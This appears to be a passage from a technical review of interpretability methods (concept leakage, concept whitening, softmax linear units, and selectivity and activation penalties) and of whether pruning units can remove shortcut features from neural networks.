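Networks do something similar even when the task gives them no incentive. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained two units to detect 4s and 5s, using only images of other digits. They trained these units separately from the main task, which was to tell odd digits from even ones. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the correct answers were useless for the main task. A second network nevertheless classified 69% of the digits correctly from the two units' outputs, compared with 50% for guessing. The outputs varied with how much a digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and this happened to correlate with whether it was odd.

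### When the shortcut correlates with the label

Unlike the concepts in the bottleneck test, which were independent of one another, a shortcut is correlated with the label. The following illustrative calculation continues the earlier example of correlated X-rays and does not come from any of the papers.

In that example, the marker *s* and the disease *c* had a correlation of 0.8. With *s* on the marker's axis, the other axis held a multiple of *c* − 0.8*s*, which has a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Whitening therefore divides it by 0.6:

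r = (c − 0.8s) / 0.6

| Patient | Share of training data | Marker's axis, *s* | Other axis, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 45% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 5% | −1 | 3 |
| Healthy, marker | 5% | 1 | −3 |
| Healthy, no marker | 45% | −1 | −0.33 |

Now somebody prunes the marker's axis and checks the result on the training data. The correlation between *r* and *s* is exactly zero, so the marker appears to be gone. Then the network goes to a hospital where the marker and the disease are independent. There the covariance of *r* and *s* is −0.8/0.6 = −1.33, the variance of *r* is 1.64/0.36 = 4.56, and the correlation is

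−1.33 / √4.56 = −0.625

The remaining axis now depends strongly on the marker, in the opposite direction. It still has the right sign for every patient in the table, but it is only 0.33 from zero for patients whose marker and disease agree, compared with 3 for the others. A little noise would be enough to misclassify the patients with the smaller margin.

The table also shows that the axis *r* can depend on the marker even when their correlation is zero, as it is in the training data. Each kind of patient has a different value of *r*, so a nonlinear layer could recover the marker completely.

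Pruning can even harm a classifier that had learned to ignore the marker. The classifier needs both axes to isolate the disease, because *c* = 0.8*s* + 0.6*r*. The widest-margin linear classifier on whitened features, which *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* analyses, learns this combination. Pruning the marker's axis then leaves 0.6*r*, which equals *c* − 0.8*s*, so the classifier now relies on the marker.

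*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats leakage as a failure of *disentanglement*, which it defines by what happens when one feature changes and another is kept fixed. Two features that are correlated through a common cause can still be changed separately. For example, patients from one hospital may be more likely to have pneumonia and more likely to have a marker on their X-rays, but printing a marker on an X-ray does not make anyone ill. An axis for the disease should therefore stay the same when a marker is added, but here adding one to a pneumonia patient's X-ray changes *r* from 3 to 0.33.

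### Measuring leakage

The *oracle impurity score* of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measures how well each unit predicts the other concepts. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict concept *j* from the unit for concept *i* and record its AUC. They then do the same with the true labels in place of the units, so that concepts that tend to occur together do not count as leakage. The score is based on the difference between the two sets of AUCs and runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1.

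A second score, the *niche impurity score*, captures information spread over several units. It leaves out the units most correlated with a concept and measures how well a new network can predict the concept from the rest. This is close to testing what information would remain after pruning, but it doesn't measure what the original classifier does.

On the five hand-built units, the oracle score was 4.7% for a clean version and 22.6% for the version with hidden slots. Four established measures of disentanglement hardly differed between the two versions.

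Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested concept whitening, on a synthetic table of numbers and two sets of computer-generated images. Whole feature maps were less pure than maps reduced to one number, which fits the first explanation from the digit test. Even the reduced maps were about as impure as the outputs of methods trained without concept labels, or more so. Bottleneck models with outputs between 0 and 1 were the purest. The images may have been hard for whitening because, as with skin lesions, nobody can crop out an example that shows only one concept.

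Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on pictures of simple shapes after giving 75% of the pictures a background shade that depended on the class. The shade had no concept label. The model did better than a normally trained one on validation data with the same shades. On the original pictures it still recognised the concepts accurately but struggled to predict the classes, although the classes follow entirely from the concepts. Its impurity scores were also higher. The researchers infer that the concept units also encoded the background. All of a bottleneck model's units are labelled, so it can only encode an unlabelled shortcut in those units. In this case, checking the accuracy of each concept would not have revealed the shortcut.

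Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, criticise the oracle score. It came out well above zero even for models whose concept units can only be yes or no and which were trained separately from the classifier, so that by their definition they cannot leak. It also varied a lot between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new networks. Their alternative for a concept *i* with true value cᵢ and unit ĉᵢ is

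CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information, *y* is the task label and H(*y*) is the label's entropy, or uncertainty. This *concepts-task leakage* is the extra information that the unit has about the label compared with the concept itself. A companion score measures extra information that units share with one another.

Parisini and colleagues compared these scores with how much accuracy a model loses when its units' values are replaced with the correct concepts. A model that depends on leaked information should lose more. Across eight settings, the loss's correlation with the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In every setting, this was higher than its correlation with the oracle score, which ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. When the researchers removed a large share of the concept labels, leakage increased in 14 of 15 kinds of model.

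For models that represent each concept as a vector, Parisini and colleagues no longer subtract the information in the true concept, because estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows. A whitened feature map would have the same problem, so the more reliable score is hard to apply to the maps in which Mahinpei and colleagues found the leakage.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the units give about the label once all the true concepts are known. This measure suits unlabelled features because it excludes anything the labelled concepts already explain. But it is always zero when the concepts fully determine the labels, so it would have been zero for the model that learned the background shades.

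A leakage score near zero can also be misleading when a model doesn't predict the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the scores of Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of bottleneck model. One had almost no leakage (0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others), but it predicts the label from the image, so pruning its concept units would probably leave any shortcut in place.

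Training can also target leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a squared version of the concepts-task score to the training loss, which is meant to give each unit exactly as much information about the label as its concept has. This could push an unlabelled shortcut out of the concept units, but in a whitened layer the shortcut could move to the free axes.

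### The case for some leakage

Preventing all leakage can make a model much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that labelled concepts rarely cover everything a task requires, so a useful model must be able to carry other information. The paper demonstrates this on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 labelled concepts. A model restricted to these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional free units identified 73.3% and recognised the concepts about as well (mean AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939).

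Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The leaked information should include everything in the image that helps predict the label but is missing from the concepts. The information about each concept should also be localised in a known part of the representation, so that somebody can change it without destroying the rest. To encourage this, the training adds a loss for misclassifying an image after all the concept units have been set to their correct values.

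This loss greatly changed how the model with 500 free units used its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units this model weighted most heavily with the restricted model's top five. With the loss, an average of 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the restricted model. Without it, only 2.0 were the same. In another experiment, a network was trained with the same loss but without a loss for recognising concepts. The units that were overwritten with the correct concepts during training still came to track them, with a mean AUC of 0.81.

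These results are encouraging for pruning because they suggest that training can make a classifier use the intended unit even when hundreds of others are available. However, the free units may still contain a second copy of the concept. If correcting a unit's value improves the output, then the classifier uses that unit, but deleting it might not remove the concept.

The argument is also about accuracy and the ability to correct concepts, not about removing shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but considers them a general problem of neural networks. The first condition for benign leakage can even require a model to keep a shortcut. If the hospital's marker helps predict the training labels beyond what the rest of the X-ray shows, a model that drops the marker fails the condition.

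### Confining unlabelled features to named regions

If a layer needs free axes, training could at least restrict what they represent. Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, do this by dividing the axes into groups, each for a broad concept such as a bird's beak or nape (the back of the neck). Each group has axes for labelled sub-concepts, such as "white nape", and one or more free axes.

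The labelled sub-concepts work as in ordinary concept whitening. The new part concerns images with only a broad label, such as a nape of unspecified colour. Training aligns each of these images with whichever axis in the group already responds to it most, by adding a second term to the usual objective for the rotation:

λ Σ (average over the examples of group S of the largest qⱼᵀψ(z) with j in S)

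where λ sets the weight of the term. If a kind of nape has no axis of its own, its images should collect on the free axis for napes instead of on an axis that has nothing to do with birds' necks.

To test this, Barton and colleagues labelled black, green, red and white napes but gave blue ones only the broad label. The eight images that most activated the free axis showed birds with a consistent nape colour that none of the labelled axes covered. They conclude that the method isolated the blue napes, but a few top images are weak evidence, as with the unlabelled axis for lesion borders.

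In the larger of two sets of bird concepts, with 36 sub-concepts in nine groups, the mean purity of the axes (measured as AUC) was 0.822 in one of the deeper layers of ResNet18, compared with 0.670 for ordinary concept whitening. For objects in photographs of scenes, the difference largely disappeared in deeper layers. Barton and colleagues attribute this contrast between birds and scenes to how similar the groups are. Animals, food and sports equipment are easy to separate, while a bird's nape, back and throat are next to each other and often look alike.

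Some information still crosses between groups. In another comparison on the larger bird set, the axes' mean AUC was 0.865 for distinguishing a sub-concept from others in its group, and 0.616 for distinguishing it from all other concepts. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the purity of 0.822, since both appear to be measured against all other concepts.

The loss in accuracy depended on which layer Barton and colleagues replaced. Most losses were below 2 percentage points, and all were below 5. For birds, accuracy rose slightly in ResNet50 and DenseNet161. Barton and colleagues did not prune any axes, so the effect of removing a free axis or a whole group remains unknown.

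Several of the images that most activated the axis labelled "green nape" showed birds in front of green leaves, which Barton and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. Pruning this axis would probably also remove some of the network's ability to detect foliage. Impurity scores can miss such a fault. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested them on models whose concept predictions depended on the wrong part of an image, and the scores indicated no impurity. The paper proposes instead changing parts of the image away from the concept and checking whether the prediction changes, which for the green nape could mean recolouring the leaves.

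The method also requires someone to name the broad groups and collect cropped examples of them. This is easier than anticipating each shortcut. A hospital could define a group for anything printed on an X-ray and leave free axes in it for markings nobody has noticed yet. The method would not catch a shortcut that falls outside every group, such as a slight difference in brightness between two scanners.

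## Softmax linear units in language models

Concept whitening depends on labelled examples. Another approach is to change the network so that single neurons tend to come to represent features of any kind during ordinary training, and then find out which neuron represents which feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried this in language models at Anthropic in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They wanted neurons that people could understand, but such neurons might also be easier to prune without affecting other features.

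A language model predicts the next *token* of a text, a word or piece of a word. In the hidden layer of each block, a nonlinear *activation function* turns each neuron's input into its output. The softmax linear unit replaces this function and needs no labels.

### The activation function

Many language models use an activation function called GeLU, which is approximately

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

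The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so a neuron passes on large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax gives every neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a neuron with a somewhat larger input gets a much larger share. Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share, so a large input to one neuron reduces the output of all the others. For a layer of four neurons, Elhage and colleagues give these examples:

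SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In the first example, the two large inputs get shares of about 0.48 each and the small ones about 0.02, so the small ones shrink to almost zero. In the second, the single large input keeps most of its value, at 3.79 before rounding. In the third, all four neurons get the same share, so each one's output is a quarter of its input.

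A feature on a single neuron looks like the second example, and a feature spread over the layer looks like the third. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) allow a fair comparison because both have length 4. SoLU reduces the first to length 3.79 and the second to length 1. In general, SoLU divides a feature's length by *n* when the feature is spread evenly over a layer of *n* neurons. Later layers then receive only a weak signal, so training tends to reach a lower loss when an important feature has its own neuron.

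SoLU also penalises some kinds of neuron sharing. Suppose two features each add 2 to the input of the same neuron, and the other three neurons have inputs of zero. One feature alone gives an output of 1.42, but both together give 3.79, which is more than twice as much. This disproportionate increase makes it harder for later layers to recover which features were present. Two features that never occur together don't have this problem, so SoLU doesn't prevent them from sharing a neuron.

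### What it costs in performance

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a *LayerNorm* after the activation function. For each token, LayerNorm subtracts the average over the layer's neurons, divides by their standard deviation, and then usually applies a learned scale and offset to each neuron.

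The researchers trained models with and without this combination, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and converted each difference in loss into an effective size. An effective size of 1.05 means that a SoLU model predicts text as well as an ordinary model 5% larger. All the SoLU models had effective sizes between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest model had one of 1.01. In most cases the losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, differed by no more than about 0.01. Results on seven standard tests were also similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. Training the SoLU models took less than 1% longer. The comparison may slightly favour the ordinary models, because the researchers reused settings from earlier work on those models and did not tune any for SoLU.

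Two models with the same loss can differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared small SoLU and GeLU models by stitching, or feeding the early layers of one model into the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Feeding early SoLU layers into later GeLU layers raised the loss more than the reverse. The difficulty of training the linear map doesn't seem to explain this, since SoLU models were easier to stitch to themselves than GeLU models were. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Their models had only three or four layers, and they caution that the result may not hold for much larger ones.

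SoLU can reduce performance far more in other architectures. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU and LayerNorm to small image networks and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from the blocks of MobileNetV2 and V3, two designs for phones, but by only about 1% in networks built from ConvNeXt blocks. They attribute the difference to how much each design relies on overlapping features. Because they put SoLU at the end of each block and kept the original activation functions, their result doesn't contradict the one for language models, but it shows that LayerNorm doesn't always make up for the drop in performance.

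### Rating neurons without knowing the model

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues picked 60 random neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. The raters, who were some of the researchers, did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the activating tokens highlighted, and had one or two minutes to look for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "the word *apple*" or "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

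| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement appeared in all four smaller models, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the difference between 42% and 33% is only five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or training very deep models may weaken the effect.

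A third 16-layer model had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from LayerNorm instead of the competition between neurons, but 60 neurons are too few to tell how much.

Some of the neurons respond to very specific kinds of text. One neuron in the one-layer model was active on base64, which encodes computer data as long strings of random-looking letters and digits. In a one-layer model, researchers can see directly how each neuron changes the prediction of the next token. This neuron made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, which fits the text that activates it. This match is stronger evidence than the ratings provide, although other neurons may have the same function.

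Larger models divided features more finely. Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a single neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model seemed to split into neurons for individual characters in a larger one. Removing a broad feature from a large SoLU model, such as all knowledge of German, might therefore require finding many neurons, even if each one is interpretable.

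### Weak activations

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this way of rating neurons. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped this would also indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made that seem less likely, especially in networks designed to make strong activations clean. They no longer consider the rating a good guide for designing monosemantic models.

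One rater judged the ordinary models about 20% interpretable, while the other two judged them about 40% interpretable. All three gave the SoLU models about 60%. From later conversations, the researchers got the impression that the first rater was less willing to ignore small activations. The effect of SoLU may therefore be larger under a stricter standard, but the researchers hesitate to conclude much from one person.

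The raters also saw few examples in which the pattern was present but the neuron did not activate. They would therefore have counted a neuron that responds to only half the phrases about music as a music neuron. Pruning it would leave the model's response to the other half in place.

### How LayerNorm brings back spread-out features

The added LayerNorm explains why weak activations matter so much in this design. If every value in a layer is multiplied by the same positive number α, the average and the standard deviation are multiplied by α too, so the result of LayerNorm doesn't change:

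LN(αx) = LN(x)

The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model that used x · exp(x) instead of SoLU would therefore make the same predictions. The exponential still increases large inputs relative to small ones. But when SoLU shrinks all of a layer's activations because the only feature present is spread across many neurons, LayerNorm scales them back up.

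The following four-neuron example, which is not from the paper, illustrates this. One feature adds 4 to the first neuron, and another adds 1 to each of the second and third. The example omits LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
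| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature looks negligible next to the single-neuron feature. After LayerNorm, both vectors have length 2, so later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength when it occurs alone. The main exception is a feature spread perfectly evenly over the whole layer, like (1, 1, 1, 1), which LayerNorm removes when it subtracts the average. When the single-neuron and spread-out features occur together, the spread-out one almost disappears, leaving the second and third neurons only 0.03 above the fourth, compared with 2 when it occurs alone.

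Elhage and colleagues suspect that real SoLU models also contain two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate when present, while the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. The researchers interpreted neurons from their values before LayerNorm, where the second tier is almost invisible. They describe LayerNorm as a way for superposition to be "smuggled through" in small activations.

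To check this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from across the neuron's range of activation by whether they fit this description, taking some from before LayerNorm and some from after it. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm. He knew which group each example came from as he sorted, so the result could be biased, but the researchers considered the effect too striking to dismiss. They had the same impression after looking less formally at various other neurons.

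SoLU alone made models worse. Adding LayerNorm restored performance but also let spread-out features through again, which Elhage and colleagues regard as circumstantial evidence that language models need superposition. However, at least part of the recovery may have a simpler explanation, which is that LayerNorm corrects the scale of the activations. This was their original reason for trying it. If one neuron in a layer of 3,072 has an input of 4 and the rest have inputs of 0, the softmax gives that neuron a weight of less than 2%, so its SoLU output is only 0.07. Correcting such small values could help training even if the model had no spread-out features.

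### What pruning a neuron would do

No published experiment appears to have removed a chosen feature from a SoLU model and measured what else changed, so the consequences below are inferences from the design and the four-neuron example.

Pruning a neuron removes its weak activations along with its strong ones. If the neuron for "left" and "right" also carries small parts of many unrelated features, pruning it removes those parts too. Pruning one neuron probably does little damage, because many other neurons also carry each of those features. The damage could add up when pruning dozens of neurons, as Marks and colleagues did when they tried to remove gender from the profession classifier.

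A feature spread thinly over many neurons would survive for the same reason. This is a serious problem for unlabelled shortcuts. SoLU doesn't treat shortcuts differently from other features, so whether a shortcut gets its own neuron presumably depends on how common it is and how much it helps with prediction. Somebody reading through the neurons could discover a frequent and very useful shortcut, which might well get its own neuron, but a weaker one could stay in the second tier, where none of the neurons that carry it would look related to it. Elhage and colleagues warn that looking only at the values before LayerNorm could give a false sense of understanding all the features.

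Because of LayerNorm, pruning one neuron also changes the others. If both features in the table are present, pruning the first neuron before LayerNorm leaves the layer at (0, 0.04, 0.04, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1, 1, −1). This removes the single-neuron feature completely but raises the spread-out feature from almost nothing to full strength. If the spread-out feature is a second shortcut, it could start to influence the model's output in texts where it previously had little effect.

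Pruning the first neuron after LayerNorm avoids disturbing the other feature, because the other three values don't change. But LayerNorm has already used the first neuron's value to compute the average and standard deviation, so the other neurons still depend on it. In this example, they are 1, 1 and −1 when only the spread-out feature is present, and −0.57, −0.57 and −0.60 when both features are present. A later layer could use these values to detect whether the pruned feature was there.

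Concept whitening doesn't have this problem, because its averages and covariances stay fixed when the network is in use. In a real SoLU layer with thousands of neurons, several aligned features are probably often active at once, and removing one should then change the scale less than it does here.

Ordinary language models also contain LayerNorms, in other positions. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes them as an obstacle to interpretation because they make a model's components more interconnected. The paper reports removing every LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models by training them a little further, which raised the largest model's loss by only about 0.03. The same method might remove the extra LayerNorm from a SoLU model. But GPT-2 doesn't use SoLU, and if spread-out features depend on the extra LayerNorm, removing it could bring back the original drop in performance.

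The nearest thing to a removal test is a 2023 hackathon project, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023). It followed a suggestion in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* by Neel Nanda (2023), who also worked on the original SoLU paper. Nanda had listed the LayerNorm question as an open problem and suggested looking for neurons with a low activation before LayerNorm but a large effect on the model's prediction. Bagiński and colleagues took the 10% of activations that were smallest before LayerNorm in a one-layer SoLU model, ablated the corresponding values after it and measured the change in loss. If LayerNorm were making weak activations influential, a group of these values might have stood out with an unusually large effect. No such group appeared, either in this test or when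 they repeated it with all the activations.

Bagiński and colleagues also looked for places in the text where the whole layer mattered a lot but no single neuron was much more active than the rest. LayerNorm didn't scale up activations at these places more than at random ones. They conclude that the question remains open, and they warn that they worked quickly and did not check the results carefully. The first test could also have missed the effect, because when a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each may have only a small influence. And since they ablated values after LayerNorm, they couldn't have seen how removing a neuron rescales the others.

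### Later use

SoLU has been used more in research than in working language models. Nanda released pairs of small models with one to four layers. The models in each pair have the same starting weights and order of training data, and differ only in whether they use SoLU or GeLU. Brown and colleagues used some of his small models for their stitching experiments. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used a six-layer SoLU model to test a program that automatically describes which words activate each neuron, and in which contexts. They chose it because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret, so their use of it isn't new evidence about SoLU. Hugging Face's page for *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, a one-layer SoLU model, still showed about 23,000 downloads in a month in mid-2026, although automated downloads could account for many of these.

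*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes SoLU models as uncommon and treats this as a limitation of the work on neuron graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents SoLU as an earlier attempt whose main weakness is that LayerNorm brings superposition back, and suggests that constraining the whole network may work better than changing one layer. Researchers at Anthropic had given up on the approach by 2023. That year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported that neurons can stay polysemantic even in models trained to have only one active at a time, because the prediction loss can favour sharing neurons between features.

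## Penalties for selective and sparse units

SoLU changes the activation function but not the training loss. Researchers can also add a loss term that rewards or penalises units for responding narrowly, or limit how many units or connections a network may use. These methods need no concept labels, and researchers can vary their strength to measure how much accuracy a network loses when its units respond more narrowly.

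### Removing class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether image networks depend most on the units that respond mainly to one class of images. They averaged each unit's activation over the images of each class and computed a *class-selectivity index*:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

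They then ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and removing a highly selective unit often had almost no effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, selective units mattered no more than others.

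Overall loss can hide the effect of removing a single unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues in which removing a class-selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the unit responded to most. Accuracy for other classes often rose enough to compensate. Another complication is that removing a unit changes little when other units carry the same information.

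The damage also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from the CIFAR-10 networks, either setting them to zero or freezing them at their average activation, and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage. A likely reason is that these units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive a zero, while the average may be a value the unit rarely takes. If a marker unit outputs 1 when the marker is there and 0 when it isn't, freezing it at 0.5 sends later layers half the marker signal on every X-ray. In a whitened layer the average is zero, so the two methods are the same.

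Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. For shortcuts this difference matters a great deal. Take the earlier X-rays in which the marker *s* and the disease *c* agree 90% of the time, and three units that output zero when their input is negative:

| Unit | Average, pneumonia | Average, healthy | SI on these X-rays | SI where marker and disease are independent |
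|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only, max(0, c) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marker only, max(0, s) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mixed, max(0, c + s) | 1.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed unit scores as high on class selectivity as the disease unit, and the marker unit scores almost as high. A unit that perfectly detects pacemakers would score 0 if pacemakers were equally common in both groups. Training for class selectivity could therefore produce the mixed units that make pruning fail.

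### Training for and against class selectivity

Ablation shows how a finished network copes without a unit that was there throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the index to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean SI)

*Cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classification, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

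Penalising selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, only when the mean selectivity index fell below about 0.10. Without the penalty, the index was 0.35 and the network classified 51.6% of test images correctly. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from accuracy without the penalty.

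The penalty did not improve networks trained on CIFAR-10, but Leavitt and Morcos could use it to reduce selectivity in ResNet20 by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. In VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percent.

Rewarding selectivity in ResNet18 significantly reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and by α = 5 accuracy was down to about 25%. The drop was steeper in ResNet20. Applying the selectivity term only to the first three layers or only to the last three gave similar results, so the drop in accuracy doesn't seem to come just from forcing early layers, which detect edges and colours, to tell classes apart.

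A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selective directions away from individual units, as in the mixed layer of the first worked example. To check whether this had happened, Leavitt and Morcos searched each network for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Selectivity fell in these combinations too, so the penalty had reduced it rather than just moving it out of individual units.

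They also checked whether rewarding selectivity had made units silent for most images, and found that it hadn't. In networks that had already lost accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. This limits what the experiment can show about removable units, because a unit can respond most strongly to one class and still respond to nearly every image. The experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by making units selective for classes, which may be quite different from the loss caused by giving each feature its own unit.

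### Penalising activity

An *activation penalty* ignores classes and rewards units for staying silent. Training minimises

task loss + λ Σ|h|

where the sum runs over the activations *h* of the units in a layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 4 and 8, so the penalty favours putting a feature on one unit. A network can also evade it by halving its activations and doubling the weights that read them, unless something limits the weights.

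Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compared this penalty with a gentler method in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated data with 512 known features, each present in one example out of 64, so about eight occurred at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer was trained to recover all 512. They called a neuron monosemantic if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all of them.

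With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Monosemanticity did not increase the loss in this case, and it depended on which of several equally good solutions training found.

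The monosemantic neurons all had a negative *bias*. The bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one works as a threshold. Compressing 512 features into 64 numbers makes each feature look slightly like many others, and the threshold keeps a neuron from activating when its input is only this interference.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron activates at that setting, so training can't begin. They let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons started to activate, and stopped shrinking them halfway through training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

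The best network trained with an activation penalty was about as monosemantic as one trained with the bias method, and its loss was similar. Neurons stay polysemantic if the activation penalty is weak or the biases shrink too quickly. A strong penalty reduces performance on the task, and training is slow if the biases shrink too slowly.

The number of neurons a monosemantic layer needs depends on the number of features. In an experiment with 512 features, networks with 128 neurons or fewer had the same loss whether or not their biases started negative. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did better. Jermyn and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that polysemanticity helps a network compensate for having too few neurons. A layer needed only modestly more neurons than features to give every feature at least one neuron of its own.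 Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so this rule can't be used to work out how wide its layers would need to be.

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of about 65 neurons that responded to most features. The group grew with the compressed input, from 33 neurons for 32 numbers to 130 for 128. Together these neurons make a linear correction that adjusts the output's confidence. Pruning a feature's own neuron would probably leave a faint trace of the feature in this group. If a feature has two neurons, they work together to separate real occurrences of the feature from interference, so removing the feature requires pruning both.

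The method also depends on features being rare. Monosemantic neurons became scarcer as more features occurred together, and almost none were left when a typical example contained about twice as many features as the input had dimensions. On a second task, calculating absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases no longer reliably produced them.

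### Why cross-entropy can favour shared neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks to minimise squared error. Bricken and colleagues, who include Jermyn, found that limiting activity did not make their language models monosemantic, and they attribute this to language models minimising cross-entropy instead. They had expected monosemantic models that performed poorly but were still useful for research.

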